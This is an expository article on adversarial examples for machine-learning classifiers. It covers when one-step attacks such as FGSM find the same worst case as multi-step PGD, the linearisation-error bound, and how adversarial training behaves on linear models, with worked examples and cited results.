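# Do one-step defence analyses on linear models hold against multi-step adversarial attacks?

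## One-step attacks, multi-step attacks and the condition that links them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier assigns it to the wrong class. For example, the pixels of a photograph might change too little for a person to notice. Finding such an alteration is an optimisation problem that is hard for most classifiers, with linear classifiers the main exception. A linear classifier's scores respond to each feature of the input at a constant rate, so a gradient calculation is often enough to find the most damaging small change. Many arguments about how to defend classifiers are based on this linear case. Neural networks are not linear, however, and an attacker may recompute the gradient as often as time and computing power allow. Whether a defence that looks sound in the linear, one-step analysis still works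 against such an attacker depends largely on how far the model departs from linearity within the range of changes the attacker can make.

### Classifiers, margins and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with weights θ does on an input x whose correct class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

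The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change δ that the attacker may add to x, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each feature may change by at most ε, so the allowed set is a box around x. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ may be at most ε, so the allowed set is a ball around x. For the same ε, the box is much larger than the ball in high dimensions. Its corners are √d · ε from x, where d is the number of features. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 features, so a corner of the box is about 55 times as far from x as the surface of the ball.

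In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets poorly match real attackers, but defend them as a well-defined test that a model should at least pass. One of their definitions of robustness is the worst loss that any change within the budget can cause, averaged over the data. Enumeration or an optimal attack would in theory give this number exactly, but this is usually intractable, so researchers approximate it.

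### FGSM, the one-step attack

The cheapest approximation replaces the loss by a straight line. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then L(x + δ) is roughly L(x) + g·δ. In the ℓ∞ case the sum g·δ is largest when every feature moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, that is, ε‖g‖₁. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in this way:

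x + ε · sign(g)

With an ℓ2 budget, the best step is the gradient scaled to length ε, which gives x + ε · g/‖g‖₂ and a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this as the "Fast Gradient L₂" method, abbreviated here as FGM. In both cases the predicted rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget.

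The one-step attack is exact for a linear classifier with two classes and approximate for networks, though the approximation is often good. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25. One step gave a maxout network (a type of piecewise-linear network) an error rate of 89.4%.

### PGD, the multi-step attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

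x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the point to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For the ℓ∞ box, projection means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value. For the ℓ2 ball, it means shrinking the change to length ε if it is longer, and the attacker uses the gradient divided by its ℓ2 length in place of the sign. The attack is called projected gradient descent, although it performs ascent on the loss. A single step of size ε from the original input is FGSM.

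Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began each run from a random point in the allowed set instead of from x. According to Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, this random start is the only difference between PGD and an earlier iterative version of FGSM, and it made the attack significantly stronger. The random start matters most where the gradient at x is uninformative. Attackers also restart from several random points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

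The result of a multi-step attack depends on its settings. A common recipe uses a step size of about ε/10 and the cross-entropy loss. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found this recipe suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over the preceding year.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Ordinary training chooses the weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training chooses the weights that make the average worst-case loss small. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

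min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice defenders approximate it with an attack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM, weighting the losses on the clean and perturbed inputs equally. FGSM solves the inner problem for a linear approximation of the loss, so FGSM training minimises L + ε‖g‖₁ to first order.

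Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes it as the percentage of points for which the attack could not find an adversarial example, so it depends on the attack as well as on the model. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, and any attack short of the optimum gives only an upper limit on the true value. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, under their strongest attack. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues lowered the figure for the same network to 44.03% with a better-tuned search, at a budget of 8/255 (eight brightness levels on the 0–255 scale).

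### Successful and failed one-step attacks

If FGSM fools a model on some input, then an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. An attacker allowed a hundred steps can try FGSM first and keep the result, so the model is vulnerable to that attacker too. A particular PGD run might follow another path and miss that example, but the model would still be vulnerable.

A failed FGSM attack shows only that the model classifies one point in the budget correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) state in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because one working attack is enough to break a defence. As a practical check, they add that multi-step attacks should do at least as well as one-step attacks, so when FGSM does better than PGD, the PGD search has probably got stuck. This is a symptom of gradient masking,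 where the gradient no longer points to nearby errors even though they exist.

A failed FGSM attack can be far more misleading for some models than for others. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) used an ℓ∞ budget of four brightness levels to attack one CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples.

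| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Evaluating with FGSM would have overestimated the original network's robust accuracy by nearly 38 percentage points and the fine-tuned network's by about four. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around test images and found that fine-tuning had reduced it sharply. They attribute the fine-tuned network's small gap to this reduction, because extra steps gain the attacker little when the loss is nearly linear.

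### The linearisation error and the margin bound

The linearisation error γ puts a number on "nearly straight". It is the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the model and its straight-line approximation at x:

γ = max over allowed δ of | m(x + δ) − m(x) − ∇m(x)·δ |

A model with a small γ over the whole budget is locally linear. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) define γ for the loss and prove that no allowed δ can change the loss by more than |δ·∇L| + γ. Applying the same reasoning to the margin is more useful here, because its sign determines whether the classifier is right.

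The derivation takes two lines. By the definition of γ, the margin at any allowed point is at least m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ − γ. By Hölder's inequality, ∇m(x)·δ cannot fall below −ε times the dual norm of the gradient, written here as ‖∇m(x)‖′. Hence, for every δ in the budget,

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖′ − γ

If the right-hand side is positive, no attack succeeds on this input, however many steps it takes and whether or not it uses gradients. The number of steps does not appear in the inequality. For an input with margin 2, a budget of 0.1 and a gradient whose dual norm is 12, the linear analysis predicts a worst-case margin of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. If γ is 0.3, the true worst-case margin is at least 0.5, so the input is safe. If γ is 1, the bound is −0.2, which does not show whether the input is safe.

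With more than two classes, the margin has kinks where two rival classes tie for second place. The remedy is to give each rival its own pairwise margin, gradient and γ, and to require every bound to be positive.

If γ is known, the inequality also means that a failed one-step attack counts as some evidence of robustness. Suppose the attacker takes one step, using the full budget in the direction that the gradient predicts will reduce the margin most. The margin there is at most m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖′ + γ, and the minimum margin within the budget is at least m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖′ − γ. The two differ by at most 2γ, so if the one-step attack leaves a margin larger than 2γ, no other attack within the budget can succeed.

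### Curvature as a limit on γ

For smooth models, calculus supplies a ceiling on γ. The second-order remainder in Taylor's theorem is half of δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, at some point between x and x + δ. In the ℓ2 case this gives

γ ≤ ½ ε² K

where K is the largest curvature (the largest absolute eigenvalue of H) anywhere in the ball. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove an equivalent result in terms of distance. To change the class, an attacker must move at least R, or else at least m(x) divided by ‖∇m(x)‖′ + ½RK, for any radius R one cares to pick. Setting R = ε recovers the condition above. The gradient term shrinks in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε², so on a smooth model a one-step conclusion becomes reliable once the budget is small enough.

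The theorem of Mustafa and colleagues also covers ℓ∞ budgets, but the appropriate measure of curvature for these can be up to d times the largest eigenvalue, because the corners of the ℓ∞ box are far from its centre. For a CIFAR-10 image, this factor can reach 3,072 at equal ε.

A model with a single feature shows how curvature can make FGSM fail where PGD succeeds. Let the margin be 1 − 200δ² and the budget 0.1. The gradient is zero at δ = 0, so FGSM does not move and the attack fails, even though the margin is −1 at δ = 0.1. PGD from a random start would find this point at once, since the slope is non-zero everywhere except δ = 0. The curvature is 400, so the ceiling on γ is ½ × 0.01 × 400 = 2. The bound is then 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, which equals the true minimum margin.

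If the sign is changed so that the margin is 1 + 200δ², the curvature and γ stay the same and the bound is still −1, but the model is safe at every point. The condition is therefore sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because γ also counts deviations that raise the margin. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) argues that small gradients alone do not make a model robust, and the first example supports this. The paper also calls low curvature "necessary", which is too strong, because high curvature removes the guarantee but does not necessarily remove robustness.

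### Why the condition is hard to use

Computing γ requires searching the perturbation budget for the point where the linear approximation fits worst. The attack searches the same set, and both searches can get stuck before reaching the maximum. Qin and colleagues estimated γ with 50 steps of PGD, which was enough for comparing and training networks. But a search that stops short of the maximum underestimates γ and so makes the bound look better than it is. A defender who relies on such an estimate still depends on a search that may have missed the worst case, as they would if they only tested the model against attacks.

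Sampling random points is no better, because the linear approximation tends to fail in the direction of the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced piecewise-linear networks along straight lines from an input and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random ones. The input and its FGSM counterpart lay in different linear regions, which also counts against the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that FGSM works because networks are close to linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the average alignment between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

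A proven upper bound on curvature makes the search unnecessary. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) derived one for networks with smooth activation functions, but they note that a loose bound makes the resulting guarantee vacuous. They had to penalise the bound during training to get useful results, and even then the share of MNIST digits with a guarantee fell from 69.79% for two-layer networks to 53.19% for four-layer ones.

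Their ceiling does not apply to networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. Its γ is not zero, because the gradient jumps from one piece to the next, but putting K = 0 into the formula would give γ = 0. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) avoids second derivatives by replacing the gradient at x with the largest gradient anywhere in the budget, which makes the γ term unnecessary. That maximum is also intractable in general, and the paper bounds it only for networks with one hidden layer.

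Training can also change γ, because γ depends on the model's weights. Training against FGSM, or penalising the gradient at the training points, reduces the first-order part of the loss but doesn't stop γ from growing. Raghunathan and colleagues note that such defences have produced surfaces that curve sharply right next to the training points. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Qin and colleagues, γ for the loss was on the order of 10 after training with one or two PGD steps and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. A linear analysis of the model before training may therefore not describe the trained model, which is why some later methods penalise γ directly.

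## Two-class linear classifiers, where one step finds the worst case

A two-class linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. With labels y = ±1, the margin is y(w·x + b), which matches the earlier definition if the two classes score plus and minus half of w·x + b. Changing the input by δ changes the margin by exactly y w·δ, for any input x. The margin's linearisation error γ is therefore zero for every budget, the margin bound becomes an equality, and a second gradient gives an attacker no new information.

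### The worst-case loss in closed form

Suppose the loss is a function h of the margin that falls as the margin rises. The usual example is the logistic loss, h(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is cross-entropy for two classes. Then, for a budget in any norm,

max over allowed δ of h(m(x + δ)) = h( m(x) − ε‖w‖′ )

where ‖w‖′ is the dual norm of the weights.

By the margin bound with γ = 0, no perturbation can push the margin below m(x) − ε‖w‖′. Because h is decreasing, no perturbation can push the loss above the right-hand side. Both limits are reached by δ = −εy · sign(w) for an ℓ∞ budget, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and by δ = −εy · w/‖w‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget, which lowers it by ε‖w‖₂.

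FGSM and FGM compute exactly these two perturbations. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is h′(m) · y · w, and h′(m) is negative, so the gradient points along −yw. The size of h′(m) depends on the input, but it has no effect because FGSM takes only the sign of the gradient and FGM divides the gradient by its length. This requires h′(m) to be non-zero. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use, is flat for margins above 1, so FGSM on that loss would not move such an input. An attacker can avoid this problem by stepping against the gradient of the margin instead.

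On these models, PGD can never do better than a single step, and it can do worse if it stops too early. It recomputes the gradient at every step and always gets a positive multiple of −yw. With an ℓ∞ budget and a start at x, each step moves every feature by α in the same direction until clipping holds it at ε, so PGD reaches the FGSM point after ε/α steps, rounded up. From a random start, a feature may have to cross its whole interval, which takes at most 2ε/α steps, rounded up. With an ℓ2 budget and a random start, PGD only approaches the worst point. Once δ is on the surface of the ball and close to the worst direction, each step multiplies the remaining angle by about ε/(ε + α), which reduces it by a fifth when α is ε/4.

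The closed form also makes evaluation exact. No attack within budget ε can cause an error on an input whose margin exceeds ε‖w‖′. The fraction of inputs with margins above this threshold is the true robust accuracy, so measuring it requires no attack tuning. For a single input, the smallest budget that can reduce the margin to zero is m(x)/‖w‖′. If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, FGSM followed by clipping is still optimal for ℓ∞ budgets, because it moves each feature to whichever end of its allowed interval lowers the margin most. The margin may then fall by less than ε‖w‖₁.

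### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) has a margin of 0.6 on an input with label y = +1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. FGSM adds (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) to the input. This lowers the margin by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, which is the budget times the ℓ1 norm of w (0.1 × 3.5), and leaves a margin of 0.25.

Each of four PGD steps of size 0.025 lowers the margin by 0.025 × 3.5 = 0.0875. The margin goes from 0.6 to 0.5125, 0.425, 0.3375 and finally 0.25, at the same point that FGSM reached. A fifth step would change nothing, because every feature is already at its limit. The classifier stays correct, as it would for any ℓ∞ budget below 0.6/3.5, or about 0.171. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the worst margin is higher, about 0.371, because the ℓ2 norm of w is 2.29.

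The logistic loss is not linear in the perturbation. It rises from 0.437 to 0.576, while the linear estimate from the gradient at the original input is slightly lower, at 0.562. FGSM still finds the worst perturbation because the loss decreases as the margin grows, so it is largest where the margin is smallest. To test whether one step is enough, it is therefore better to measure γ on the margin than on the loss.

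### Logistic regression and ℓ1 weight decay

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a model has n features and the average size of a weight is a, an ℓ∞ attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can shift the score by up to εan. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the average weight size is 0.05 and each pixel can change by up to a quarter of its range (ε = 0.25), the attacker can shift the score by 9.8.

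"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. Since FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for this model, 99% is the true worst-case error rate when each pixel can change by at most ε. The 89.4% error rate reported for a maxout network is only a lower bound on that network's worst-case error.

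The closed form turns adversarial training into ordinary minimisation. Training logistic regression on worst-case inputs means minimising the average of

log(1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b) ))

Goodfellow and colleagues' printed formula also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y, which would make the attack help the classifier whenever y = −1. Their derivation gives the version above instead.

Adversarial training resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which discourages large weights by adding λ‖w‖₁ to the ordinary loss for some constant λ, but adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss. An example whose worst-case margin is M therefore pushes ‖w‖₁ down with strength ε/(1 + eᴹ). This is half of ε when M is zero and less than a hundredth of ε when M is 5, so the penalty fades as the model becomes confident. Weight decay keeps pushing with strength λ however large the margins are, which is why Goodfellow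 and colleagues call it more "worst case" than adversarial training. They add that the penalty is not guaranteed to fade, because a model that already fits its training data poorly never reaches large margins, and adversarial training makes its fit worse.

Adversarial training and weight decay also differ when some w classifies all the training data correctly even under attack. Doubling w and b then doubles every worst-case margin, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. In this case, adversarial training controls only the direction of w, while weight decay limits its length.

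The paper also compares adversarial training with an ℓ1 weight penalty on maxout networks. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results on MNIST, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit. The two numbers are not on a common scale, since ε limits the change to the input and the coefficient sets the strength of a penalty on one layer's weights. The experiment does show that the near-equivalence suggested by the logistic formula is a poor guide to networks.

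### Why training stays slow although the attack is exact

For linear models, the inner maximisation in adversarial training has a closed-form solution, so the minimax problem becomes a single convex problem in which every local minimum is global. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, start from this closed form for a general norm and point out that PGD training reduces to FGSM training for these models. The extra attack steps use computing time but return the same perturbation. They make the same point about many other refinements from deep learning, most of which aim to improve the inner maximisation.

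The minimisation over the weights is still slow with ordinary gradient descent because ‖w‖₁ is a sum of absolute values, each with a kink at zero. Near the minimum of a smooth function, the gradient shrinks, so a fixed step size produces smaller and smaller moves. But the slope of |wᵢ| is +1 or −1 however close wᵢ is to zero, so with a fixed step size, a weight whose best value is zero keeps jumping from one side to the other. Shrinking the step size prevents this but slows everything else down. The problem affects many weights, because training against ℓ∞ attacks tends to produce solutions with many weights at exactly zero.

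Ribeiro and colleagues quantify this with worst-case convergence rates. FGSM training has a non-smooth objective, and after k iterations with full gradients, the upper bound on the distance from the best objective value shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For a smooth convex objective the rate is 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many iterations in the non-smooth case, ten times as many in the smooth case and about three times as many in the smooth case with momentum.

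They move the kink out of the objective by introducing an extra variable t, replacing the penalty ε‖w‖′ with ρt for a fixed constant ρ, and requiring ρt to be at least ε‖w‖′. The objective is then smooth, and after each gradient step the algorithm projects (w, t) back onto the set that satisfies the constraint. This is also projected gradient descent, but over the model's weights instead of the input. For an ℓ∞ attack, the projection requires little more than sorting the weights.

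On MNIST with ε = 0.01, the new solvers approached the optimum faster than FGSM training, both with full gradients and with single-example gradients. With single-example gradients, the smooth formulation alone doesn't improve the 1/√k convergence rate. It reaches 1/k only when combined with SAGA, which reduces noise in the gradient estimates. If a linear model still performs badly after FGSM training, a stronger attack would not help, but a better optimiser might.

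### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Linear models are convenient for studying how adversarial training affects a classifier because the exact attack is so simple. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used them to argue that robustness can reduce accuracy on clean inputs, even with unlimited data.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" uses a data distribution with one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature x₁ equals the label y with probability p, such as 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, on the order of 1/√d. One weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all d has mean ηy and variance only 1/d. With η = 3/√d, a classifier that takes the sign of the average is right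 more than 99% of the time.

That classifier has weight 1/d on each weak feature, so the ℓ1 norm of its weights is 1 and an ℓ∞ attacker lowers every margin by ε. The typical margin is η, so an attack with ε = 2η lowers it to −η, and the accuracy falls below 1%. For d = 10,000, this ε is 0.06. The strong feature has size 1, so the same attacker cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses x₁ alone keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

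The main theorem covers any classifier on this distribution, not only linear ones. If the clean accuracy is at least 1 − τ, then the robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most τp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%.

The proof uses an attacker who subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which makes the weak features indistinguishable from those of the opposite class. Let A be the probability that the classifier disagrees with the weak features' class when x₁ supports that class, and B the same probability when x₁ supports the other class. The error rate on clean data is pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most τ by assumption, so B is at most (τ − pA)/(1 − p). Under attack the weak features point to the wrong class, so the classifier is right only when it disagrees with them,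 which happens with probability pB + (1 − p)A. Substituting the limit on B into this expression, and using p ≥ ½, gives the bound. The attacker uses no gradients or other information about the classifier, so the result applies equally to deep networks and cannot fail because a one-step attack was too weak.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove a theorem about training that relies on the exact linear attack. For a support vector machine with weights of unit length, η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975, ordinary training gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% against ε ≥ 2η. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero, which leaves both accuracies at p for any budget below 1. A positive weight wᵢ on a weak feature adds ηwᵢ to the average margin, but the attack subtracts εwᵢ, so the weight lowers the average margin under attack whenever ε exceeds η. Tsipras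 and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to logistic regression, but it does not cover networks.

In their linear experiment, on MNIST 5s and 7s with ε = 0.2, the adversarially trained classifier put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by ε, as predicted. On the training images, clean accuracy fell from 98.38% to 94.05% and robust accuracy rose from 13.69% to 76.05%. The test figures are less trustworthy because they give the adversarially trained model 74.65% accuracy under attack and 70.05% without it, which is impossible when the attacker may leave the input unchanged. Ordinary training on only the few pixels most strongly correlated with the label produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

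For deep networks the evidence is empirical. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks against PGD with a random start, and on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets they obtained these accuracies:

| ε | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, robust | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
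| 8/255 | 92.20% | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

The trade-off remained when training mixed clean and perturbed images half and half. At 8/255, the mix raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. On MNIST the loss of clean accuracy was much smaller. Clean accuracy rose from 99.31% to 99.36% at ε = 0.1 and fell to 97.37% only at ε = 0.3. With few training images, adversarial training even improved clean accuracy on MNIST, which Tsipras and colleagues compare to adding varied training data.

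These results agree with the theorem but do not show that it explains them. The theorem applies to a distribution where no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, because an allowed shift turns one class's weak features into the other's. If CIFAR-10 is not like that, the lost accuracy must come from the training method or a shortage of data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), the main reply, takes this view. It argues that in common image datasets, images from different classes are more than twice the usual budget apart, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists in principle. On this account, current training methods lose accuracy because they do not keep the learned function stable enough around the data, or because the networks generalise poorly.

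The disagreement is about the data, and it would remain even if every attack were exact. The separation argument is strong for the images measured so far, but a finite sample cannot rule out closer pairs among other images. Even if a good classifier exists, a training method may not find it. The practical problem remains, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) is a recent attempt to reconcile clean accuracy with robustness in adversarial training.

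### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

In the trade-off above, adversarial training does improve robustness. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) presents a linear setting in which adversarial training also lowers robust accuracy, even though training and testing use the same attack and that attack finds the exact worst case.

In the setting Clarysse and colleagues study, the label depends on one feature, which equals +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The other d − 1 features are normally distributed noise. The attacker may change only the informative feature, by less than r/2, so the true class never changes. They call this attack directed because it uses its whole budget to remove information about the class. Classifying by the sign of the informative feature is perfectly accurate and robust. But the number of training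 examples n is smaller than d − 1, so some combination of noise features also separates the training set perfectly.

On separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of w that maximises the smallest margin among the training examples. Let g be the largest such margin, per unit length of w, that the noise features can achieve alone. Ordinary training weights the informative feature and the noise in the ratio r to 2g. Adversarial training with budget ε_tr is equivalent to moving every training point towards the true boundary by ε_tr and then training as usual, so the ratio becomes (r − 2ε_tr) to 2g. The informative feature now separates the training points less well, so the classifier relies more on noise that doesn't help it classify new data.

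For noise of variance 1, the robust error on new data with test budget ε_te is

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_tr)(r/2 − ε_te) / g )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The expression rises strictly with ε_tr, so every increase in the training budget makes the classifier less robust. In one of their simulations r was 12, d was 1,000, n was 50 and the test budget was 4. The margin g is then close to √((d − 1)/n), or about 4.5. With these values the formula gives a robust error of roughly 0.4% after ordinary training and 19% after adversarial training with a matching budget of 4.

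The theorem extends to small ℓ1 budgets, for which the exact attack puts its whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. In simulations, the harm grew with the ratio of features to examples until ordinary training also failed to pick out the informative feature. The gap between the two methods then narrowed.

Clarysse and colleagues had no theorem for networks, so they used the linear mechanism to choose experiments. They looked for image changes that act on the object itself and trained on small datasets. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains photos of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. An attacker could brighten or darken the bird by up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, or blur it as if it were moving. Each attack has a single setting, such as the brightness level, and they searched a grid of values for the worst one, so the evaluation did not depend on gradients.

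With 20 training images, the robust error of pretrained networks rose with the training budget under both attacks. The networks made more mistakes on clean images, which outweighed a small drop in the share of predictions that the attack could change. Stopping training early narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary training but did not close it. Under the lighting attack, robust error was 33.5% with adversarial training and 29.1% with ordinary training. With more images, adversarial training gave the lower robust error, and for motion blur 50 images were enough. The lighting result also held for two other network architectures.

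On small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attacker could black out a 2 by 2 square of pixels, adversarial training again did worse than ordinary training. Searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training raised the robust error further. This result fits the linear analysis, in which the training attack is already exact and the harm comes from the shifted training points. The usual worry about adversarial training is the opposite, that a weak training attack leaves the model open to a stronger one.

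These experiments support the mechanism in networks, but only for directed attacks. Clarysse and colleagues also trained networks on small Waterbirds datasets against the more common ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, and tested them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. Adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy, but it raised robust accuracy. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, ordinary training left a robust error of 100%, which adversarial training reduced. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacker can exploit a network's reliance on thousands of uninformative features, which the attacker in the theorem cannot change. The theorem is therefore no reason to avoid adversarial training against ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks when data are scarce.

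## Linear models on which gradient attacks miss the worst case

One gradient step finds the worst case for a two-class linear classifier because the loss always falls as the margin rises, the margin is a single linear function of the input, and the attacker can spend the whole budget in the best direction. Each of these conditions can fail even when the model is linear. Squared loss rises on both sides of the target, a third class gives the attacker more than one direction to choose from, and limits on pixel values can make part of a step useless.

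### Squared loss

Linear regression predicts a number x·β for an input x, where β is a vector of weights. The squared loss is r², where r = y − x·β is the residual, the gap between the target y and the prediction. A perturbation δ changes the residual to r − δ·β. With an ℓ∞ budget, δ·β can take any value between −ε‖β‖₁ and ε‖β‖₁, and the loss is largest when the attacker pushes the prediction further from the target on the side where it already lies. Hence

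max over allowed δ of (y − (x + δ)·β)² = (|r| + ε‖β‖₁)²

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) states this result for any norm, with the dual norm in place of the ℓ1 norm.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −2rβ. If the residual r is not zero, FGSM moves the prediction away from the target by the full ε‖β‖₁ and reaches the worst case. The gradient is zero when r is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged, as does PGD started at the input, however many steps it takes. With β = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the worst-case loss when r is zero is 0.35², or about 0.12, while both attacks leave the loss at 0.

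Expanding the square gives r² + 2ε|r|‖β‖₁ + ε²‖β‖₁². The gradient accounts only for the middle term. The last term is the linearisation error γ of the loss. It is the same for every input, and when the residual is zero, it is the entire effect of the attack.

When the attacker does not know the target, the natural substitute is the model's own output, which makes the residual zero and the one-step attack useless. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) gives the example of a model that adds colour to grey photographs, where the true colours are generally unknown. To avoid the problem, the paper takes the gradient at a random point near the input.

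Training can also produce zero residuals. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues study models with more features than training examples, where many weight vectors fit the data exactly. They prove that if the examples are linearly independent and the training budget is below a threshold, adversarial training picks the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. In their simulation with 60 examples, the threshold rose as they added features. The true worst-case loss of an exact fit is ε²‖β‖₁², which is lower for smaller weights, but FGSM would give a loss of zero for every exact fit. FGSM uses only the residual's sign, so rounding errors that make the residual slightly non-zero often hide this problem. In later work on training algorithms, Ribeiro and colleagues use a regression solver that divides by the residuals, and they add a very small constant because zero residuals are common.

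When the residual is zero, a random start gives PGD a non-zero gradient, and PGD reaches the worst case in either direction because both ends of the range have the same loss. But when the residual is small and non-zero, a random start can weaken the attack. Suppose there is one feature with β = 3.5, the budget is 0.1 and the residual is 0.05. The attacker can shift the prediction by 0.35 either way, so the worst loss is 0.40² = 0.16. A uniform random start changes the sign of the residual with probability 3/7, or about 43%, which reverses the gradient, and PGD then ends at a loss of 0.30² = 0.09. FGSM from the original input always finds 0.16.

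This matters less with many features, because their random changes largely cancel. For 784 weights of equal size, the typical random shift is about 2% of the largest possible shift, so a random start rarely changes the sign of a residual much larger than the typical shift. When the residual is not much larger, the two ends have similar losses. An attacker can avoid the issue by evaluating both δ = ε · sign(β) and δ = −ε · sign(β) and keeping the one with the higher loss.

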